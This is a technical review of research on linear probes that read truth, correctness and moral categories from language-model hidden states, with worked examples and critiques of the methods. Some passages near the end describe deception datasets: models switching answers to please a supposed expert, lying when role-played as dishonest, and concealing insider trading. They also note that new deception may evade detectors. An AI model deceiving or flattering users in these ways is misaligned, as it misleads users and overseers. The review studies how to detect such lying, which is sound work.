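The first studies of truth probes date from 2022 to 2024. The models they tested are out of date, but later studies still use the same methods and datasets.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to estimate the probability that a statement was true from the internal states of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tried five layers between the 16th and the 32nd, which is the last. They trained on five topics at a time and tested on a sixth, so the network couldn't succeed by learning facts about one topic. It separated true from false statements with high accuracy, and they concluded that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true.

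People can only label what they know themselves, which limits any method that needs labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". One of the two must be true and the other false. CCS records a state for each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from all "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all "No" states, so that the last word itself no longer separates the groups. A linear probe turns the two states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

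[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term is added, which is smaller when one of the two probabilities is closer to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings.

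Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' outputs and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model's states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The states seemed to preserve the right answer even when the output was wrong.

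Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe that returns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, has a loss of exactly 0. This proves that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

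Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. In another version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. CCS also gave much the same answers as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. This suggests that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast between the paired texts and much less from the consistency requirement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues similarly that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is their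 wording, but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, build on CCS to test whether 16 models represent a harmful statement and its negation as opposites. As a control, they replace "not" with the meaningless "ttt". This lowered scores only in the models that had consistently separated the two statements, which suggests that the probes had responded to the negation. The control is a sensible check for a probe trained without labels, but the statements mostly express stereotypes, so the results provide little evidence about factual knowledge.

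In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two truth probes, CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, on LLaMA 30b (the model named in their online summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in the training data. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs.

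Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the best case for a linear truth direction. Their probes, which included difference-of-means probes, generalized to other topics and new types of statement when trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic. Probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also used patching to locate information about a statement's truth at its final token. When they shifted states along the probe direction, a model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This intervention is better evidence than probe accuracy because it suggests that the model uses the direction, at least when it is prompted to judge whether a statement is true.

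### Why a probe can be exactly wrong about negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p (for polarity) be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate a state as

state = average for the topic + τ t_G + τ p t_P

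The general direction t_G points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

In a small example without the topic average, the perpendicular vectors t_G and t_P are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and each state is (τ, 2τp). The average state is (1, 2) for true affirmative statements and (−1, −2) for false ones, so a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along (1, 2).

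| Statement | τ | p | State | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe scores 5τ on affirmative statements and −3τ on negated ones. Its AUROC is 1 on the first kind and 0 on the second, so it has the negated statements exactly the wrong way round. In general the two scores are

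affirmative: τ (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

negated: τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe's accuracy on negated statements therefore depends on whether t_P or t_G is longer. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, every negated statement scores 0, so the probe can't distinguish true from false. If t_G is longer, the probe labels them correctly. When the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the averages and the probe direction is t_G, as in the last column.

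The table also shows that t_P responds only to whether the city is in the country, regardless of the "not". The second entry of the state is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and negative for the two statements about Australia.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six topics. Projecting onto t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 for both polarities together. They found no third important direction in statements with "and" or "or" or in German translations, and several other models had a similar pair. However, the two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation among the unprocessed states. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The states evidently contain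 topic-specific features that correlate with truth, so a probe trained on only one topic may learn those.

They then built a classifier from t_G and a second direction that indicates whether a statement is negated. They trained it only on simple statements about topics like cities and chemical elements, then applied it to role-play, such as an estate agent who has a reason to hide a termite problem. It correctly classified 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 90.5% for a difference-of-means probe, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This transfer is impressive, but in the termite example the prompt mentions the termites, so the classifier may have detected that the reply contradicts the prompt, which doesn't require stored knowledge.

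### The truth direction changes with depth

Most of this work examined one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at every layer of four models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks that require different numbers of steps. The numbers below are for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

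| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. |
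| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on F0 were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. When they applied the same probes to the negated statements of F1, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4–10. The probes began to work on F1 only in the middle layers. The F0 result alone therefore doesn't show that the model has settled whether a statement is true by layer 4.

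They then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the states lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' directions. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, the same layer number that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, it was about 0.33 for each. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was falling.

These shares fit the calculation above fairly well. A direction's share of the variation grows with the square of its length, so lengths of 1 and 2 give a ratio of 1 to 4, close to the measured ratio at layer 7. The formula predicts inverted scores on negations at layer 7, roughly chance-level scores at layer 12 and correct scores in later layers. The match can only be approximate, because logistic probes don't simply follow the difference of means. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transition in the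 model's processing, not a universal feature of how models represent truth.

They also say that early probes capture surface features such as polarity, but this seems to understate what the early layers encode. Every statement in F0 is affirmative, so polarity alone could not separate true from false. A simpler reading is that the early states already encode whether Paris and France go together, and that the model combines this with the "not" only later. The early probe would then detect an association between two names rather than the truth of the sentence, and that association may well come from the model's weights.

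### Harder statements

Probes reached almost perfect scores on F0–F3 in the early to middle layers. On the counting tasks F4 and F5 and the arithmetic tasks, they couldn't detect truth until much later layers, and they scored lower on most of these tasks. F3 was probably easier because a model can solve it without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. The AUROC dropped when Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, but changed little more with four or five.

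Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for one trained on F4 itself. Probes trained on A1 did worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and even those trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3. At layer 25, the probe direction accounted for 17% of the variation among states for F0, but only about 1% for F4 and 0.5% for A3.

These results don't establish that there is no general truth direction. Poulis and colleagues argue that the failure to transfer from F3 to F4 can't come from the model's lack of ability, since a probe can read the truth of F4 statements. But that probe's score of 0.82 is far from perfect, and they didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. If a model can't work out in one pass whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) is 13, it may not represent the equation as either true or false, and a good belief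 probe should then be near chance. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty and length increase together. The results do show that an F0 probe can't serve as a general lie detector for these models. Other work varies the kind of truth rather than the difficulty, and Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific.

### What changes when the prompt asks for a verdict

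Poulis and colleagues next put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0–F2, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. When probes trained on the bare statements were tested on the new states, their AUROC fell sharply at some layers for F0 and F1, and at all layers for F3–F5. Transfer between some tasks improved, however. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic (A2) transferred only weakly to F0–F2 with bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to assess the statement. Transfer to the harder factual tasks remained poor. Instructions also had an effect in the Gemma models, but the clearest gain there was in transfer from the counting tasks to F0–F2.

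To test whether any additional words would move the states, Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." and kept "Answer:". These controls also changed the directions, though less than a request for a verdict did, and they didn't produce the same improvement in transfer. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements.

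These controls suggest that a probe can read different things from the two kinds of prompt. After "Answer:", the model is about to output a verdict, so its state at that position must contain the verdict by the final layer. A probe can then succeed by reading the upcoming "yes" or "no", which has the same form whether the question is about a sum or a city. After a bare statement, the model has no verdict to output, so whatever the probe reads must be there for another reason. Poulis and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a probe trained after "Answer:" measures something closer to the model's output, while a probe trained on bare statements is more likely to measure something the model doesn't output.

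### True, false or neither

The probes described so far must classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that two labels are too few. One of their examples is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Neither place exists, so a model can't have learned anything for or against the statement, but a binary probe may still give it a high score.

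Under their definition, a statement counts as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it at least some threshold probability, and as false if its negation reaches the threshold. If neither does, the statement belongs to a third class, "neither". With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a statement at 0.6 whose negation is at 0.4 is neither true nor false for the model. They also reject four other assumptions behind earlier probes:

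- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction.
- The model has retained everything that the researchers have labelled.
- A probe's score is a reliable measure of confidence.
- The signal is at the last token.

Their own method is called sAwMIL, for sparse aware multiple-instance learning. It works as follows:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of states, one for each token. Label the bag as a whole, since nobody knows in advance which token carries the signal.
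2. Fit a linear classifier that separates, say, true statements from all others, on the assumption that only a few states in each true statement matter.
3. From the true statements, keep the highest-scoring states that also belong to the words that complete the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Count all other states as negative examples and fit the final linear probe.
4. Do the same for "false" and "neither", and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
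5. Use a further set of labelled statements to decide when the probe should abstain.

For the last step, each possible label gets a score that is high when the probabilities don't support it:

[1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of another label)] / 2

Suppose that 90% of the statements in the further set score 0.3 or less for their correct label. If the probe gives a new statement probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, "true" scores 0.25, which is below 0.3, so the probe accepts that label. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the lowest score is 0.475, which is above 0.3, so the probe abstains.

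Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They wrote statements about city locations, uses of drugs and definitions of words, about half of them containing "not". For the third class, they invented names from letter sequences that are common in real ones. They scored each probe by the correlation between predicted and actual labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, reduced in proportion to how often the probe abstained. The score was above 0.7 for every model and dataset except one. Probes trained on word definitions transferred well to cities (0.90 on average) and less well to drugs (0.72). Those trained on cities reached only 0.62 on drugs, perhaps because they had partly learned features of places.

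For comparison, they gave a difference-of-means probe a way to answer "neither" when a score looked unusual. On word definitions in the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, this probe recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements, while sAwMIL recognised almost all of them. sAwMIL had an advantage because its training included examples of "neither" statements. Still, the result confirms that a confident score from a two-way probe doesn't mean that the model has any information about the statement.

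It is less clear whether the third class measures a lack of knowledge. The probe for "neither" often did well even in early layers, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest may be sensitive to rare combinations of tokens. If so, the probe might pick out "Staakess" because it is a strange word, but fail to pick out a real village that the model knows nothing about. A harder test would use real but obscure places that the model demonstrably can't locate.

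They also conclude that the signal for truth and falsehood is often concentrated in the third quarter of a model's depth. To locate it, they add up a probe's scores layer by layer and find where the total reaches half of its final value, which was mostly at a depth between 0.5 and 0.75. But a probe that works equally well at every layer would reach that point at 0.5, and one that fails throughout the first half of the model and works equally well throughout the second half would reach it at 0.75. The result therefore shows that later layers do somewhat better overall, but it is also compatible with a signal that persists to the last layer.

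To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers cut true statements short, as in "The city of Santo Domingo is in", and shifted the state at the last token forwards or backwards along a probe direction. An intervention succeeded on a statement if one shift raised the probability of the right ending and the other lowered it, and if the forward shift had the same effect as on most other statements. The success rate averaged 80% for the "true" direction and 76% for the "false" direction, excluding models where the intervention failed altogether, such as both versions of Gemma-2-9B.

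These rates are less impressive than they look. They come from the best layer for each model, and a forward shift along the "true" direction may count as a success even if it makes the right ending less likely, as long as the effect is consistent. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad required the likelihood of the right ending to change more than that of random words, but this doesn't show how often a random direction would pass the test. The results suggest that the directions influence the output in many models, but not that models use them to determine what is true. The layers where interventions worked best were also often not the layers where probes worked best.

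### Belief, or something that accompanies truth?

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial texts in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. Identifying the kind of text makes the next statement easier to predict. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues found evidence of the same pattern in pretrained models. If truth directions generally arise this way, they may indicate that a text is of the kind that contains mostly true statements, which helps predict what comes next whether or not anything in the model corresponds to belief.

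Context also affects existing probes. *Truth-Value Judgment in Language Models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) showed that placing a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true. This alone isn't evidence against the view that probes detect belief, since a person would also revise a judgment after learning something relevant, but it means that the classification applies to a statement in a particular text. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment is more worrying, because the probes tracked the opinion of one character, Alice, even though the review itself was in the prompt.

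Rewording statements is a cleaner test, because a belief shouldn't depend on how it is phrased. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the form of true and false statements and measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model. Probes separated true from false less well as the statements became less like ordinary text. Part of this decline may come from the method, since the researchers chose the best layer for each dataset using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Still, the results suggest that truth probes depend partly on familiar phrasing.

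The most basic difficulty is that the labels usually record what is true, rather than what the model takes to be true. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, a probe that measures belief should classify it as true, but the usual evaluation would count this as a mistake. Most datasets avoid the problem by using facts that the models probably know, such as the country Paris is in. For such facts, what is true, what the model takes to be true and what people often write are nearly always the same, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the three the probe detects. A better test would focus on statements that a model reliably gets wrong, and check whether the probe repeats the model's errors.

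Even then, a mismatch between probe and output would not show that the model is lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found three ways the two can disagree. In many of the cases they examined, the model's output was uncertain and the probe gave a better-calibrated probability. This is one reason some researchers now train probes on a narrower label, namely whether the model's own answer is correct.

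## What do the directions of several probes show that their scores do not?

Researchers can train one probe to recognise correct answers to trivia questions, another for arithmetic and a third for biology. All three may score well whether or not they read the same thing from the model's states, so researchers compare the probes' weight vectors to find out.

The usual way to compare probe directions is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair and put the values in a table called the *cosine matrix*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A state in Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 entries, and the cosine of two random directions in that space typically differs from 0 by about 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though the directions are still 73 degrees apart.

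In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between them. Over all pairs, though, the cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred. They conclude that each task has its own geometry of truth.

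In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for correct against incorrect answers on three benchmarks. The cosines between these directions were even smaller, below 0.15 in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A direction from science questions also worked on related school subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They infer that the models keep different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces.

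Poor transfer is good evidence that the probes differ. The small cosines between their directions add less evidence than they seem to, because two perpendicular probes can classify the same data in the same way.

### Perpendicular probes can agree

Suppose the first entry of a state has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. One probe has the direction (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). The cosine between the two directions is 0, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

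| State | Score from (1, 1) | Score from (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

Both probes give positive scores to the first two states and negative scores to the last two. Their directions differ only in the weight on the second entry, which varies too little across the states to change the classification.

*Mahalanobis cosine similarity* takes this into account by weighting each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

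cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / ( √(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv) )

u and v are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. In this example, its diagonal holds the variances 9 and 1. The numerator is 9 − 1 = 8, and each square root is √(9 + 1), so the result is 8/10 = 0.8. This is also the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores in the table.

Real states vary much more unevenly across dimensions than in this example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found fewer than 200 effective dimensions in the 8,192-dimensional states it analysed from Llama-3.3-70B. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the plain cosine and can hide a real similarity between probes.

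Another finding by Azizian and colleagues may have a similar explanation. They trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and the probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the state. When several entries vary together, such a penalty tends to leave weight on one of them and set the other weights to zero, so two probes can read the same information from different entries.

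### Why the Mahalanobis cosine tracks transfer

The directions of two probes, together with the covariance of task B's states, give the correlation between the probes' scores on task B. This correlation can be used to predict how well a probe trained on task A will do on task B, by comparing it with a reference probe trained on task B. If the reference probe separates the two classes well, its scores closely follow the labels, so a probe whose scores correlate highly with the reference scores also correlates highly with the labels and transfers well.

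Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out the exact relation. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the two classes on task B, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe is also close to the best possible one and separates the classes widely, then

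Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine | 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

As s grows, both quantities level off similarly, so the relation between them is almost linear. Across 24 datasets, three models and several layers, a line fitted to the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer scores (R² ≥ 0.93), compared with 6% to 72% for the plain cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine fitted less well (79%) when the reference was a difference-of-means probe, which is a reason for caution in applying it to directions like those of Armstrong and colleagues.

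The relation follows from fairly mild assumptions, so we learn little about language models from a close fit. The measure also doesn't save any labelling, because the reference probe needs labelled data from task B, and anyone who has those data can test the first probe on them directly. It is mainly useful for interpretation, because it shows whether two directions differ in a way that matters for the data.

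### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues had first reported this pattern in February 2026, in a study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
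| Ethical | Whether it is wrong to tell a jury the correct information |

They also built a dataset of *sycophantic lying*. The model first answered science and mathematics questions without any context. It then received the same questions from a supposed expert who named an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest cases, the expert named the answer the model had already given. Since the model agrees with the user in both cases, a probe can't tell lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

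In another dataset, for *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies. They also included older tests in which a model deceives in pursuit of a goal, for example by concealing insider trading.

Each logistic probe was trained on states from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply, and had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of the older deception tests. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the truth probes reached only about 0.55. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

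The labels explain part of this. On expectation-inverted data, a perfect probe for literal truth would score 0, because every true statement counts as a lie. The score of 0.28 in the other direction suggests that the expectation-inverted probe partly tracks literal truth with the sign reversed. The sycophancy labels are also questionable, since a model that switches its answer may be treating the expert's opinion as evidence. If its estimate of the right answer has changed, a probe that reads that estimate should score near 0.5.

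Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, and the plain cosine for 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some with almost perfect transfer. This undermines the argument that perpendicular directions show separate notions of truth, although it doesn't explain away the cases where transfer fails.

Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that training a model to be a chat assistant separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, however, the difference appeared only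 when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The comparison also can't show that the change in geometry causes sycophancy.

### Does failed transfer rule out a shared direction?

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, even though many individual probes had failed to transfer. A probe trained on one dataset may combine a general signal with a signal specific to that dataset that causes errors on others, as in the earlier failure on negated statements.

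A joint probe can also succeed when the datasets represent truth along unrelated directions. Suppose that true and false statements have the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one dataset, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe trained on the first has the direction (1, 0) and gives every statement in the second a score of 0. A probe trained on both has the direction (1, 1), which separates both datasets perfectly but is only the sum of the two unrelated directions.

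Azizian and colleagues found something close to this second case. Their probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as one made by summing the weights of the seven single-task probes. When they trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Leaving a dataset out is the more demanding test because it shows whether a direction would work on a kind of falsehood the researchers hadn't thought to include. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

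A staged version of iterative null-space projection was used to isolate general and specific directions. The first stage covered all datasets together, and the accuracy of the first direction it found ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After directions shared by smaller groups of datasets were also removed, probes trained on single datasets still worked on their own dataset but were near chance on most others.

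In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes for the remaining kinds kept working on their own data, but transferred to some datasets and not to others. They conclude that truth directions lie on a spectrum from general to specific. The experiments support this as a description of what linear probes can read, but they don't show that the general directions correspond to a single signal in the model rather than a sum of several signals, like (1, 1).

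Interventions gave some evidence that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest. They added general and dataset-specific directions to the output of one feed-forward block in Llama-8B. For 1,024 factual questions, they measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. The dataset-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, raising the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07, lowering the odds by about 7%. They suggest that only the specific directions influence the output.

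These effects are small, and they are hard to interpret without a comparison to random directions of equal length. The test also favours directions from factual datasets, because all the questions are factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Still, the result suggests that a direction can be good for detection but poor for steering.

### From "moral or not" to six moral categories

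The probes discussed so far all test for some version of truth or correctness, but comparing directions can also show how a model arranges several different properties. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint from August 2026, does this for morality. Earlier papers in the same series trained one probe to distinguish moral from neutral sentences. This one trains six, one for each category in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. The categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

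Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three possible outcomes:

- *Collapse*: the six directions are nearly the same, with cosines near 1. The probes detect only that a sentence is about morality.
- *Isolation*: the directions are perpendicular, so the categories are separate and unrelated.
- *Integration*: the cosines are between 0 and 1 and reflect how the categories relate to one another.

This is the cosine matrix for layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model:

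| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Sanctity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The mean is 0.26, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as integration. Among other OLMo models, the range was similar in a mixture-of-experts model (in which only some of the weights process each token) and slightly lower in a 7-billion-parameter model.

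A second measure is the *effective dimension* of the set of directions, the number of principal components that account for 90% of the variation among them. It was 5 at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the average direction first, after which six directions can span at most five dimensions, and six random directions would also give 5. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but still takes the value to rule out collapse. The low cosines do rule it out, but the effective dimension does not seem to, because subtracting the average removes whatever the directions share. Six directions with pairwise cosines of 0.95 would also have an effective dimension of 5 if their small differences were unrelated.

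Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the method itself produces positive cosines by building six probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013. In both sets, each sentence had its own closely matched counterpart. When six non-moral concepts shared one pool of neutral sentences instead, the mean cosine rose to 0.53. Subtraction alone should produce some increase of this kind, because if a, b and n are unrelated vectors of equal length, a − n and b − n have a cosine of 0.5.

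The control is good evidence that the moral probes share something, but weaker evidence that what they share is moral. The control properties, such as tense and topic, were chosen to be varied, while the moral categories are related. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the preprint does not rule out emotion as the shared part. Six related categories, such as six emotions or six kinds of crime, would make a stricter control.

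### How well do the data determine the directions?

Each moral probe had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples (32 moral sentences and their 32 neutral counterparts), so it could fit any labelling of them. Accuracy on held-out sentences was nearly perfect, but each test set had only 16 sentences, and even 16 correct out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

Reblitz-Richardson used *bootstrap resampling* to test how stable the directions were. Each of the 200 repetitions per probe involved drawing 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed, retraining the probe, and taking the cosine between the new direction and the original. The average cosine was mostly 0.74–0.80 in the first few layers and 0.80–0.85 in layers 6–15, with one value just below 0.8. The preprint treats 0.8 as stable and relies mainly on the later layers.

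But a bootstrap sample reuses the original sentences, so it is a weaker guide to the direction that new sentences would give. If sampling noise adds to the direction, a bootstrap cosine of c corresponds to a cosine of about 2 − 1/c² between probes trained on two independent samples, which is only 0.51 for c = 0.82. Noise of this size would also roughly halve the cosines between categories, so their true mean could be nearer 0.5 than the measured 0.26. This rough calculation suggests that small samples make the categories look more separate than they are.

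Reblitz-Richardson also estimated directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a published set of independently written scenarios. The two datasets' directions for the same category had cosines of only 0.07–0.21, while directions for different categories within the original dataset had a mean cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Reblitz-Richardson counts the positive values as a replication, but "care" in one dataset was less similar to "care" in the other than to the other categories in its own dataset. This may be partly because there were only five vignettes per category and the categories within a dataset shared their neutral sentences.

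Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. At layer 7, the mean cosine similarity between probe directions was 0.265 within these groups and 0.260 across them. Reblitz-Richardson compared this difference with the difference for every other split of the six categories into two groups of three. There are only ten splits in total, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. The lowest p-value in the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.40. The preprint reports no evidence for the predicted groups but does not claim that they are absent.

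The paper reports that care and sanctity often fall into the same cluster, and suggests that both concern protection. The cosines don't support this well, because care and sanctity were less similar than the average pair in all three layers with a published matrix. They may cluster together because neither is close to the other four.

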